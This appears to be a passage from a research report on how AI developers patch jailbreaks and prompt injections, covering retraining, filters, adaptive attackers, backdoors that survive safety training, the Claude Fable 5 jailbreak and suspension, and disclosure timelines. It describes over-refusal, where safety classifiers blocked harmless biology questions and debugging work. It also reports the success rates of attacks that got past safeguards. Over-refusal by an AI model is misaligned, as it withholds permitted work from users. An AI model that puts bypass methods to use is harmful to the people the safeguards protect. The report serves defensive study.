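In tests that included both retraining and a change around the model, the change around the model helped more. The Gemini row exaggerates the difference, though. The warning told the model not to reveal private information, which was what the attackers were after. It would also hinder a user who wanted to share such information with someone they trust. Gemini 2.5 was also more capable than Gemini 2.0, and Shi and colleagues think this probably made the benefit of the training look smaller against attacks written in ordinary language.

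The Claude row compares Sonnet 4 with Opus 4.5, a newer model from a different product line. Without safeguards, Sonnet 4's direct successor, Sonnet 4.5, did no better than Sonnet 4. A new version can therefore fail to reduce a weakness, even at a company that trains its models against injections.

Retraining can make some fast fixes unnecessary. Guo and colleagues found that repeating the instructions, or having a second model rewrite the answers, made the original GPT-5 Mini more robust but slightly less capable. After retraining, such measures added little robustness and reduced capability more, and some made the model both less robust and less capable. The monitor, however, was still useful against an attacker that adapted to the model. A developer that retrains should therefore test whether it can remove earlier fixes, and count any savings as a benefit of retraining.

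Even a combination of training and safeguards can fail against an attacker who keeps trying. VentureBeat reports figures from Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6. A single prompt injection against an agent operating a computer's graphical interface worked 17.8% of the time without safeguards. Over 200 attempts, the chance that at least one would work was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

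### Does retraining fix the cause?

Shi and colleagues argue that filters don't fix the root cause of injections, which is that the model confuses instructions it should trust with data it shouldn't. Retraining is meant to correct that confusion. If it does, the model should also resist attacks that were not in its training data.

One encouraging result comes from *AttentionSwitch* (2026), which describes a method that adjusts selected attention heads, the parts of a model that relate words to one another. After training on plainly worded harmful requests alone, the model rejected 96.4% of attacks, compared with 96.6% after training that also included two families of jailbreaks. It had learned something more general than the wording of particular attacks. In both cases, however, its over-refusal rate was about 10%, meaning that it also rejected some harmless requests.

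Adaptive attackers, who adjust their methods to the defence, are a harder test. When Shi and colleagues reused injections built against Gemini 2.0, the success rate fell from 92% on that model to 18% on Gemini 2.5. When they built new injections against Gemini 2.5, the success rate, averaged over three attack methods and two scenarios, fell only from 89% to 42%. The first test alone would therefore have led the developers to greatly overestimate the new model's robustness. One method almost stopped working, but another still succeeded in 94.6% of cases in the calendar scenario.

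How well retraining works also depends on how the developer produces the training attacks. Three of the 12 defences in *The Attacker Moves Second* train on attacks prepared in advance, and all three failed against adaptive attackers. The paper cites a lesson from earlier work on image recognition, where training gave meaningful robustness only if new attacks were generated against the model as it learned, and then only against the kinds of attack used in training.

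OpenAI did generate attacks this way when it trained GPT-5 Mini, and afterwards human testers who could refine their attacks succeeded on about a third as many tasks. The chance that any single attempt would work fell from 1.5% to 0.4%. But an automated attacker could still learn to beat the retrained model, and its success rate climbed steadily as Guo and colleagues trained it.

The results also depend on whether a model is trained to match answers or activations. In Shah and colleagues' tests, both methods greatly reduced the success of fixed jailbreaks. An adaptive attacker, which succeeded almost every time against the original models, did much better against models trained to match answers than against most of those trained to match activations. Training on activations kept the attacker's success near zero on three of the five models. The jailbreak results are promising, although the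 models were far smaller than the leading commercial ones. On one of the five models, neither method held up against prompt injections.

Canale's work on backdoors suggests why retraining may miss attacks the developer doesn't know about. A backdoor is a hidden trigger, which Canale deliberately planted in the models he tested. When the training data included the trigger, 128 to 256 examples were enough to remove the backdoor. When he gave the models general safety training without the trigger, the backdoor survived in four of the five model sizes. A developer faces a similar problem with a jailbreak that nobody has found, although a jailbreak is not a planted backdoor.

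Howe and colleagues found that when the defender doubled the computing power it used for adversarial training, the attacker could keep the same success rate with a smaller percentage increase in its own. This advantage shrank as models grew, so it might eventually disappear. Most of this evidence again comes from text classifiers.

Commercial models have nevertheless improved quickly against injections. According to Anthropic's May 2026 system card, as reported by VentureBeat, professional testers hijacked Claude Opus 4.8's browser agent 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged. Anthropic reports that the next model, Opus 5, improved more on prompt injection than on any other area of its agent safety tests. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attacks succeeded across 129 browser scenarios. That result is for Anthropic's own software, so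 the safeguards around the model may account for part of it. On a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, the attack success rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5.

### What else changes with the weights

A model trained to refuse jailbreaks may also refuse harmless requests that resemble them. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) compares several training methods on Google's models. In the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, the method that worked best against jailbreaks cut their success rate on one test from 71.3% to 1.8%. The share of harmless but suspicious-looking prompts that the model answered fell from 93.3% to 88.5%. A drop that small could be chance in a single model, but the method also lowered the share in two other Gemma models. Another method, which trains the model's activations, left 13.5% of the jailbreaks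 working but caused no measurable drop in the share of harmless prompts answered.

Developers can limit this side effect by including harmless requests that look forbidden in the training data, but they will miss the benefit if they measure only robustness. When Guo and colleagues repeated their training without these requests, average robustness rose from 94.1% to 95.7%. However, the model's score for avoiding needless refusals fell from 95.0% to 83.1%, and its helpfulness in sensitive conversations fell from 77.3% to 61.3%.

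Retraining can also weaken abilities unrelated to safety. GPT-5 Mini's science and mathematics scores held steady after retraining, but its answers to ordinary ChatGPT questions beat those of an older OpenAI model 66% of the time, down from 71%. A score for how well its style suits users fell from 46% to 40%. Shi and colleagues report no noticeable loss of ability in Gemini 2.5. This loss, known as the "alignment tax", may be smaller in larger models. Canale cites research in which safety training reduced the abilities of models with fewer than about 10 billion weights but improved some test results for models with 13 and 52 billion.

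Training for other purposes can also undo earlier safety work. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) measured how easy a model was to attack at successive stages of training. One type of attack succeeded 90% of the time after a later stage, 40% higher than after the initial fine-tuning. Rerunning known jailbreaks against each new model, as OpenAI does, can catch this.

Some customers don't receive the new weights. Businesses that build products on a model often choose a fixed version, because a change in its behaviour could break software they have already tested. If the developer retrains the model, these customers stay exposed until they switch or the developer retires the old version. A filter in front of the model can protect them without changing the version they use.

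An update may also go wrong badly enough for the developer to withdraw it. In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, that flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive decisions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial, and it believes that together they weakened the training signal that had kept flattery in check. The new version did well in automated tests, and trial users liked it. Some expert testers thought it felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released it anyway.

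OpenAI finished releasing a model update on a Friday and recognised the problem by Sunday. That night it changed the model's instructions to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The update was not a jailbreak fix, but it shows that a developer can change a model's instructions faster than it can replace the model. Withdrawing a jailbreak fix would also bring back the old weakness with the old weights, so the developer would need to keep its earlier filter ready in case it had to withdraw the fix.

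### Why fixes wait for the next version

Many testing and release costs are the same whether an update contains one change or twenty. OpenAI therefore tests many small adjustments separately and combines them into one new model. It made five major updates to GPT-4o in the model's first year. Adding a jailbreak fix to a planned update costs much less than releasing the fix alone. However, combined changes can interact, as they did in April 2025, which makes it harder to work out which of them caused a problem.

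A repair to the current model may also not last long. The next version often has different weights, so the developer has to train the protection in again. The attack examples and correct responses are still useful, and Google included its examples in the training of Gemini 2.5. If a filter can block the jailbreak until the next version is released, a separate fine-tuning run on the current model adds little.

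The wait for the next version is sometimes short. Thezvi notes in *Claude Opus 4.8* that Opus 4.8 came only six weeks after Opus 4.7. If a separate fix took four weeks to train and test, it would protect users for two weeks before the next version replaced it.

OpenAI released the retrained model for Atlas early. The model served a single product, and the agent could ignore hidden instructions without refusing anything its users had asked for. Those instructions could also make the agent send emails or money from a user's accounts, so a delay could have harmed users. An early release for a general chatbot used by hundreds of millions of people would require much more testing and could affect many more users if it went wrong.

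## What did the emergency fix to Claude Fable 5 cost?

In June 2026, after researchers at Amazon found a way past Claude Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, Anthropic retrained a guard classifier. This is the best-documented emergency fix to a deployed model. The new classifier blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also interfered with ordinary debugging. Users also lost access to the model for about 19 days, because of a government order rather than the fix.

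### A launch with broad filters

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 together with Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, which only a small group of vetted organisations could use. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that such models are so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that criminals would have strong reasons to attack the safeguards. Guard classifiers therefore screened for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities by training another model on its answers. When a classifier flagged a request, Claude Opus 4.8, the next most capable Claude model, answered instead and the user received a notice.

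Outside testers had spent more than 1,000 hours in a bounty programme without finding a universal jailbreak, though the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short first test. Anthropic expected people to find more jailbreaks after launch, and aimed to make them slow and expensive enough that it could detect them before anyone used them at scale. To help with this, it began keeping all traffic with the model for 30 days, including that of business customers. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known reasoning test, declined to run its private questions on Fable 5 under those terms, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article on the difficulty of testing the model.

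On average, the classifiers triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, but far more often for some users. The same article reports that Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, saw fallbacks on about 8% of its tasks. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, the figure was about 35%. Vals AI, another testing firm, found that the model refused nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions. In a small anonymous test, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, the classifiers blocked 43 of 120 harmless exam questions, including all 15 on school biology, while Opus 4.8 answered all 120.

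None of the 15 questions on computer security in that test triggered a block, perhaps because they asked about concepts rather than working code. But SC Media quotes Valentina Palmiotti, a security professional who heads a research team at IBM, complaining that Fable 5 rejected even "innocuous tasks like reading a blog post."

### The safety margin

An attacker and a defender may ask for the same thing, so harmful and harmless requests overlap. Anthropic therefore sets its guards' threshold low enough to block some requests that are probably harmless. It calls these requests the safety margin, and it made this margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

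To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a model receives 100,000 requests a day, 100 of them harmful. With a narrow margin, the guard blocks 95 of the harmful requests and 500 harmless ones. With a wide margin, it blocks 99 harmful requests and 4,000 harmless ones. The wider margin therefore causes 3,500 more false positives to stop four more harmful requests, or 875 for each one. That may be justified if one missed request could help someone attack a power grid, but it may not be if the attacker could get the same answer elsewhere. Fallback makes the wider margin easier to justify because the user still gets an answer.

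The margin also limits what an attacker gains from a jailbreak. Someone who gets only slightly past the guard reaches requests inside the margin, which are unlikely to be dangerous. Anthropic classes every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by 30 June as minor in this sense.

In early July, Anthropic listed what its cybersecurity classifiers should and shouldn't block. They should block work that helps attackers much more than defenders, such as writing ransomware, and riskier professional work, such as penetration testing, in which a company pays someone to break into its systems. Anthropic expects to allow many lower-risk requests, such as looking for flaws that other models can already find, but still blocks "a large fraction" of them as a precaution. It lists debugging, secure coding and analyzing system logs as benign, so any block on these uses is a false positive by its own definition.

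A developer can reduce false positives by narrowing the margin, but this lets more harmful requests through. It can instead train a classifier that is better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. That needn't let more harmful requests through, but it requires new rules, new examples and more testing.

### From Amazon's report to the suspension

Pliny the Liberator, a hacker known for breaking AI safeguards, made the first public claim of a jailbreak shortly after the launch. He posted screenshots of answers on subjects including cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic examined the examples and concluded that Fable 5 had not produced some of them and that the rest contained only general information already in public sources. The company acknowledged that users can coax the model into continuing after it refuses, but said that this doesn't disable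 the separate classifiers. Part of the disagreement is about the word "jailbreak", which Anthropic used only for techniques that defeat its core safeguards and give meaningful help with something dangerous.

Amazon's finding had much larger consequences. Its researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, promptly told the company. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call about something else. They encouraged him to raise it with the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, which he did the same day.

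On 12 June, the administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models. Going by the timings in Anthropic's 2025 safeguards report, training and evaluating a new classifier would have taken longer than that, and putting it into production possibly days more, so withdrawal was the only response the company could have completed in time.

A letter from the Commerce Department arrived shortly after 5 p.m. It required government approval before any foreign national, including Anthropic's foreign employees, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so by about 10 p.m. it had suspended both models for everyone.

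The two sides disagree about how much warning Anthropic had. A person familiar with Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the government had given no earlier sign of concern. But an official quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) says the administration spent hours that Friday trying to persuade the company to pull the model.

### How dangerous was the jailbreak?

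The government was concerned that Fable 5 shared a model with Mythos 5, which had stronger hacking abilities than anything else on the market. An official told Axios that the administration did not consider other companies' models national security threats because they fell short of that level. At least five other companies had called officials about Fable 5. A person familiar with the government's thinking accused Anthropic of a "lack of seriousness" and said the order would never have happened if the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

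The jailbreak may have triggered the order without being the only reason for it. Fortune (2026) mentions reported concerns about unauthorised Chinese access. Herrera and Nolan cite a *Washington Post* report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5's release, after Anthropic had widened access to an earlier Mythos model.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argues that a narrow jailbreak does not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and that the same standard would stop nearly all releases by leading developers. The company then tested its claim that the capability was not unusual. Less capable models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested, including the small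 and cheap Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the single demonstration of an exploit.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but outside experts broadly agreed. Katie Moussouris, who founded Luta Security and advises the Commerce Department on technology controls, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. She says in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the successful prompts were ordinary defensive requests to repair code, followed by several manual steps. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that Amazon's concern centred on "proofs of concept", code that demonstrates a flaw. Attackers can build on this code, but security teams also use it to understand the flaw and check that a repair works.

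According to Moussouris, Amazon's researchers used code with publicly known flaws and code in which they had deliberately planted flaws. If those flaws were easy to find, weaker models would find them too, regardless of what Fable 5 could do with harder ones. Anthropic's comparison therefore shows that the reported results were harmless, but it can't show what the same technique would have led Fable 5 to do on a difficult target. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos-class models, and no public evidence contradicts this. The government gave no details of its concern in the letter.

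Dozens of security experts also criticised the order. They signed an open letter, quoted in Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), saying that the order had taken the best models away from defenders without any real risk to justify it. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal institute LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the order stood on "very shaky legal ground" because the powers it relied on were never meant for AI systems open to the public. Senator Mark Warner, quoted by CyberScoop, questioned whether security was the real motive, given the administration's hostility towards Anthropic.

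### What the new classifier did to coding

During the suspension, Anthropic worked with the government to train a classifier that targets the reported behaviour. Its figure of over 99% applies only to the technique in Amazon's report. Anthropic gives no figure for modified versions, and Peng and colleagues found that retrained guards were weaker against modified attacks. CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, examined the safeguards from before and after the change. The department's order had treated the earlier safeguards as inadequate, but Anthropic says CAISI agreed that both versions were "extraordinarily strong".

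Anthropic said the new classifier would flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but did not say how many more. The best outside measurement is *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* by Mercor, a company that tests models on professional work. Mercor ran the same tests on the June and July releases.

| Test | June release | July release | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
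| Software engineering, overall | About 65% | 54.8% | About −10 |
| Integration tasks | 61.3% | 59.3% | −2.0 |
| Debugging from system logs and measurements | 69.7% | 50.3% | −19.3 |
| Professional services tasks | 43.6% | 43.3% | −0.3 |

Almost all of the loss was in debugging, which Anthropic lists as a benign use. The score on professional services held steady, which suggests that the underlying model was as capable as before and that the new filter caused the drop, as Mercor concludes.

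The drop gives a rough idea of how often the filter fired. In June, Fable 5 scored about 20 points more than Opus 4.8, which gets 45.3% on the software test. If a diverted task scores what Opus 4.8 usually scores, losing half of that lead means the new filter diverted about half of the tasks. The true share could be quite different, since Fable 5 may have done part of the work before a switch. Still, the estimate is far above the 5% of sessions that Anthropic gave as an upper limit at launch, so an average over all users is a poor guide to how often the filter affects people who debug software for a living.

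Even with the filter, Fable 5 was better than Opus 4.8, the model it fell back to. It still led by 9.5 points on Mercor's test. A week after the return, *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench* (Ehrenberg, 2026) reported that on another coding benchmark, Fable 5 solved 29.1% of tasks to a good standard, compared with 25.0% for Opus 4.8.

Scores like these also depend on how a tester counts blocked requests. In Anthropic's apps, a flagged request goes to Opus 4.8, but a developer who connects to Fable 5 directly gets a refusal unless they turn on the fallback. A tester who counts those refusals as failures will report a much larger loss than one who lets Opus 4.8 answer.

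Vals AI's tests from before the suspension show how much this choice can matter. On a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93.2% when Opus 4.8 answered the questions it refused and 55.6% when refusals counted as failures. The first score is useful to someone who has fallback and the second to someone who doesn't, but neither measures how well Fable 5 itself understands science.

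Scores from before and after a change are also comparable only if the tasks are the same. The team behind BridgeBench, a benchmark that tests coding and how often models make things up, announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had become much less accurate, its score falling from 83.3% to 68.3%. Blockport's *BridgeBench Claim Claude Opus 4.6 ‘Nerfed’ Criticized* reports that the first score came from six tasks and the second from 30, and that results on the shared tasks had barely changed.

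Before the fix, Moussouris argued that nobody could remove the behaviour in Amazon's report without making the model worse at repairing software. Anthropic did block the technique, but Mercor's debugging scores support her main point. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she adds that the burden falls on organisations that will never qualify for Mythos 5 and so have no way around the filter.

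Some software makers see a benefit in strict filters. In Anthropic's customer interview *Securing the frontier*, the toolmaker JetBrains points out that outsiders will use models like Fable 5 to look for flaws in its products, and will find more if the classifier is less aggressive. JetBrains also uses Fable 5 to test its own products and says the model supports this work rather than blocking it. The interview appears on Anthropic's website, so some customers probably hold harsher views.

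### The cost of the order and the cost of the fix

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. It had been available for less than four days before the suspension. Subscribers were due to get it at no extra cost for the first two weeks after launch, but the suspension took up most of that time. When the model returned, they could use up to half of their weekly allowance on it until 7 July, and then had to buy credits. Some US organisations got Mythos 5 back on 26 June, after two weeks without a tool they used to defend critical software.

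Anthropic does not appear to have published how much revenue it lost from the suspension. The suspension came at a bad time, as the company had recently raised $65 billion and filed to sell shares to the public.

Anthropic's earlier timings suggest that training and evaluating a classifier took very little of the delay. Herrera and Nolan report that talks in Washington had reached an impasse by 16 June, with the controls still in place. Negotiation, joint review of the evidence and government testing probably took up most of the 19 days, so the delay is a poor estimate of how long an emergency fix takes.

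Other Claude models stayed available during the suspension, so for users it worked like a fallback applied to every request. This allows a rough comparison of how much work the suspension and the new filter each diverted. If the filter diverted an extra 5% of a user's work to Opus 4.8, it would take 380 days to divert as much as the suspension did in 19. For someone who mainly debugs software and has half of their work diverted, it would take 38 days. The suspension was therefore much worse for most people, though the filter may eventually have been worse for some programmers. The comparison leaves out the disruption of losing a model without notice.

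The order may also have made the filter stricter. Anthropic considered the jailbreak minor, and it would probably have received the lowest rating on the severity scale the company proposed afterwards. Without the order, Anthropic might have waited for a more precise classifier or done nothing. But it needed a fix that would satisfy the government quickly, and a broad filter is the quickest way to be sure of stopping one behaviour. The order may therefore be the reason some harmless requests were blocked in July.

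How much the order improved security depends on who is right about the jailbreak. Nobody could misuse Fable 5 during the 19 days it was offline, but if Anthropic's tests are right, an attacker could have gotten the same results from at least eight other models in that time.

### Why the filters started broad and became narrower

The biology classifier's history was calmer. At launch, Fable 5 sent most questions about biology and chemistry to Opus 4.8. Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons, but it was no longer confident that this was enough, partly because the new models could do real laboratory planning. In one test, they outperformed specialised models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the shell of a virus used in gene therapy. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

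Anthropic could either hold the model back for weeks or months while it taught a classifier to separate medicine from weapons research, or release it at once with nearly all of biology blocked. It chose to release at once because most people don't use the model for biology and could benefit immediately. Blocking too much was also easier to correct than blocking too little, since the company could unblock harmless questions later but could not take back help already given to someone building a weapon. At the launch, Dianne Penn of Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that the filters would block some harmless requests at first and that improvements would follow.

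The retrained classifier arrived on 7 August, 59 days after the launch, and cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. Users could now ask Fable 5 to interpret laboratory results, explain symptoms or help with a biology course, and doctors could get more help with clinical work. Virology, toxicology and molecule design stayed blocked, so the model remained unsuitable for professional biology research and drug development. The drop in fallbacks may therefore have changed little for the scientists who had most to gain from the model.

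Anthropic did not publish how many harmful requests got through before or after the change, so outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from a better classifier and how much from a narrower safety margin. The remaining false positives disrupted users less than they had in June, because blocked biology questions now went to Claude Opus 5, a newer model than Opus 4.8.

The filters on security work also loosened, though the evidence comes from newer models. MindFort, a security company, writes that Opus 5, released on 24 July, lets users look for vulnerabilities in source code and triggers its classifiers far less often than Fable 5. Fable 5.1 followed on 1 September. Kryukov and Petrov (2026), in *Agents on Rails*, tested it on programming tasks the next day and noted that "it does security work now." A programmer who switched to Fable 5.1 on the day of its release would have used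 the July model for two months.

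## How long do reported flaws stay open, in software and in AI models?

Fable 5 was one unusual case. Software has a much longer record than AI models do. Researchers have measured how quickly software vendors respond to reported security flaws, what speeds them up and how often a fix goes wrong. For AI models, only a handful of dated cases are public, and few include a confirmed fix.

### Deadlines for software vendors

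Someone who finds a software flaw usually tells the vendor privately and withholds the details for a time. Anthropic describes the usual convention as publishing after 90 days, or about 45 days after a patch if the vendor ships one sooner. The delay after a patch lets users install it before attackers learn how the flaw works.

Other organisations set different limits. The Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws from researchers and reports them to vendors, told OpenAI about a serious software flaw on 24 February 2026. According to vuln.today's *ZDI-CAN-29475* (2026), the Initiative set a deadline of 24 June, 120 days later. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that passes reports between researchers and vendors, normally publishes flaws after 45 days, whether or not a patch exists.

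Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, tested whether publicizing a flaw makes vendors patch it faster. Using records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a website that published flaws, they found that a patch was nearly two and a half times as likely to appear on any given day after a flaw became public as before.

Publishing a flaw can greatly shorten the wait for a patch. If a vendor has a 1% chance each day of patching a secret flaw, the chance that it has released a patch reaches one half after 69 days. If publication raises the daily chance to 2.5%, that takes 28 days. The real effect may be smaller than the study suggests, because a researcher may choose to publish when a patch is nearly ready. Arora and colleagues also found that vendors patched severe flaws sooner and responded more slowly when someone other than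 CERT/CC had published the flaw.

Researchers who find a flaw can press the vendor to fix it while it is still secret by setting a date on which they will publish it. Project Zero, a team at Google that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives vendors 90 days. According to Schoen (2022), *A walk through Project Zero metrics*, vendors fixed 351 of the 376 flaws the team reported from 2019 to 2021, or 93%. The average fix took 52 days in 2021, down from about 80 days in 2018. Most vendors probably do worse, since Project Zero deals mainly with large companies that know it will keep to its deadline.

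Schoen reports the time taken to write web browser fixes separately from the time taken to release them. For 40 flaws in Chrome, Google's developers had a fix in the public code after an average of 5.3 days, and users received it 24.6 days later. For 27 flaws in WebKit, the engine behind Apple's Safari, the fix took an average of 11.6 days and its release another 61.1. As with Anthropic's retrained classifiers, testing and release took most of the time.

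Users then have to install the patch, and they now have little time before attacks begin. *How Low Can You Go?* (2024), by Google's security firm Mandiant, reports that the average time from a patch's release to the first known attack fell from 63 days in 2018–19 to 32 days in 2021–22 and five days in 2023. This average excludes flaws that attackers exploited before a patch existed. Some patches take far longer than five days to reach users. MadRobot's *An unreleased Anthropic AI found an 18-year-old hole in the firmware* (2026) describes a flaw, also found by Google, in EDK II, code that starts up most servers. Fixes may take months, partly because server manufacturers have to build the repair into their own products.

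### Patches that fail or do harm

A faulty patch can crash a machine that nobody would have attacked, which gives users a reason to wait. Beattie, Arnold and colleagues (2002) modelled this choice in *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime*. When a patch first comes out, few attackers can exploit the flaw, but nobody knows whether the patch works. Over the following weeks, early users discover the bad patches while more attackers learn to exploit the flaw. The best time to install is when the falling risk of a bad patch equals the rising risk of an attack. The team estimated from historical data that the best times were 10 and 30 days after release.

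Those estimates are more than 20 years old. If the first attack comes five days after the patch, a ten-day wait is too long for any flaw that attackers are likely to use. But the reasoning still holds, and it applies to AI developers too. When a developer replaces a guard on a hosted model, which runs on the developer's own computers, it decides when to patch for all its users at once. It can first try the new guard on a small share of traffic, which reveals some faults but leaves everyone else exposed for longer. Such trials can miss problems, as OpenAI's did with GPT-4o in April 2025.

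*A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Security Patches* (Li and Paxson, 2017) examined more than 4,000 fixes for over 3,000 flaws in 682 open-source projects. About 7% of the fixes did not fully repair the flaw, and nearly 5% harmed the software. Both figures may be too low, because a bad patch is counted only if somebody notices the problem.

The study also found that a fix often appears in a project's public code weeks or months before the project announces it. An attacker who watches the code can learn about the flaw from the fix and exploit that flaw against people who don't yet know to update.

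### A backlog of software flaws

Most of these studies date from when experts found flaws one by one. AI systems now find far more of them. In Project Glasswing, Anthropic and selected partners use its Claude Mythos Preview model to search important software for flaws. Anthropic also scans open-source projects itself and reports what it finds to the people who maintain the code.

By 22 May 2026, Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 flaws in 281 projects and knew of patches for 97 (6%), according to the company's count quoted in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026). Maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 high- or critical-severity flaws it had disclosed (14%), according to a summary of its update on longform.social.

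The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, writes of the low numbers that there is "something fishy about the data" and criticises Anthropic for asking readers to trust it without releasing details. The numbers may be low because many of the reports were only weeks old. Anthropic also pointed to a shortage of maintainers' time. Maintainers were already dealing with a flood of poor AI-written bug reports, and some had asked the company to slow down so that they could design patches.

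Later figures make the age of the reports a less convincing explanation. By 2 November, Anthropic had disclosed 5,087 flaws in 680 projects and knew of 629 patches, or 12%. Even if all of those patches were for the 1,596 flaws disclosed by 22 May, at least 967 of those flaws (61%) still had no known patch after more than five months, well past the usual 90 days. Some maintainers may have repaired flaws without telling Anthropic, so the true share of unpatched flaws could be lower.

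Between the two dates, the number of disclosed flaws without a known patch also rose from 1,499 to 4,458, as Anthropic disclosed about 21 flaws a day and learned of about three patches a day. Project Zero's high fix rate came from 376 reports in three years, mostly to companies with paid security staff, so we can infer little from it about what happens when volunteers receive thousands.

AI developers could face a similar problem as automated searches find more jailbreaks. Retraining a guard can block many jailbreaks from the same attack class at once, which gives developers an advantage over software vendors, who need a separate patch for most flaws. But someone still has to read each report, reproduce the attack and decide whether the guard already covers its class.

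Software that connects AI models to other systems also has a backlog of unfixed flaws. *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* (Matthews, 2026) reports that the firm Alt Security found dozens of flaws in programs using the Model Context Protocol, a standard Anthropic introduced. Vendors had fixed the five flaws the firm had made public, but many of those it had reported privately were still unfixed. This fits the finding that publication speeds up patches, but five cases is a very small sample, and researchers often wait for a fix before they publish. None of these flaws is a jailbreak, and Alt Security did not report a breach of Anthropic's own systems.

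### Where a researcher can report a jailbreak

Publication and deadlines can speed up a fix only if a report reaches someone who can act on it. The finding that 36% of AI companies have no reporting channel comes from a broad list that includes makers of data tools and other applications. Piao and colleagues found that only 8% of companies that provide the underlying models had no channel, compared with 68% of data science and machine-learning platforms.

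Even a well-run security programme with a channel for reporting flaws may not accept jailbreaks. Company policies treated jailbreaks as a valid subject for a report in 27% of cases, compared with 71% for prompt injection and 90% for model extraction, in which someone copies a model by studying its answers.

Policies that mention AI are more likely to make promises to researchers. About two-thirds of them commit to a standard of service, such as a response time, compared with 31% of policies that don't mention AI. Two-thirds also offer safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against people who test in good faith, compared with 18%. But some companies use the service section to say that reports about AI will not get an answer within the usual time, so a commitment in the policy is not evidence of a quick reply.

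According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI and Meta all exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. Google argues that such problems need "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts" and directs people to the feedback buttons in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the buttons and found that they could report a single bad answer but couldn't describe a technique or track what happened to a report. They also disagree with Google's argument, because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Peng and colleagues' results support them on known attacks, but Google's argument has some merit for new techniques designed to get past an updated guard.

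OpenAI and Anthropic accept reports of jailbreaks related to biological and chemical weapons through bounty programmes that require a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI's agreement covers all prompts, findings and communications. Anthropic's covers jailbreaks even after the company has fixed them, unless it consents to publication. A researcher who signs may also be unable to warn another developer whose model has the same weakness.

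These agreements serve a purpose, since publishing a working jailbreak for a chemical weapon would be dangerous. But they also keep the date of the fix secret, and that date would be useful to outsiders and of little use to an attacker. Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, tests models for many leading developers and still gets no guarantee that they will act on a finding. He and Barton-Cooper report that developers dispute how serious a finding is and set their own timetable for any fix.

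Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 is more open. Anyone can report a jailbreak without signing an agreement, tell other affected developers, and publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. The programme pays nothing. It began after the government's order against Fable 5, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave think outside pressure, more than the severity of the risk, explains why cyber jailbreaks get better treatment than biological ones.

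A developer may also have a legal reason not to answer, because a written record that it knew about a danger could help someone who later sues it for negligence. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest this as one possible cause of the silence but don't show that it has affected any particular report.

### The cases with dates

The clearest public case is Time Bandit, a jailbreak of GPT-4o that the researcher David Kuszmar discovered in November 2024. He first tried to contact OpenAI directly, without success, according to SC Media. The company referred him to Bugcrowd, which handles bug reports for many firms, according to the heise online article *ChatGPT*. He then turned to CERT/CC.

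CERT/CC's *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025) reports that OpenAI received notice of the jailbreak on 16 December 2024 and had mitigated it by the time the note was published on 30 January 2025. OpenAI therefore took at most 45 days to mitigate the jailbreak after CERT/CC's notice. Because 45 days is also CERT/CC's normal disclosure deadline, the publication date may reflect that policy rather than the day of the fix. Kuszmar had discovered the jailbreak at least 16 days before the notice.

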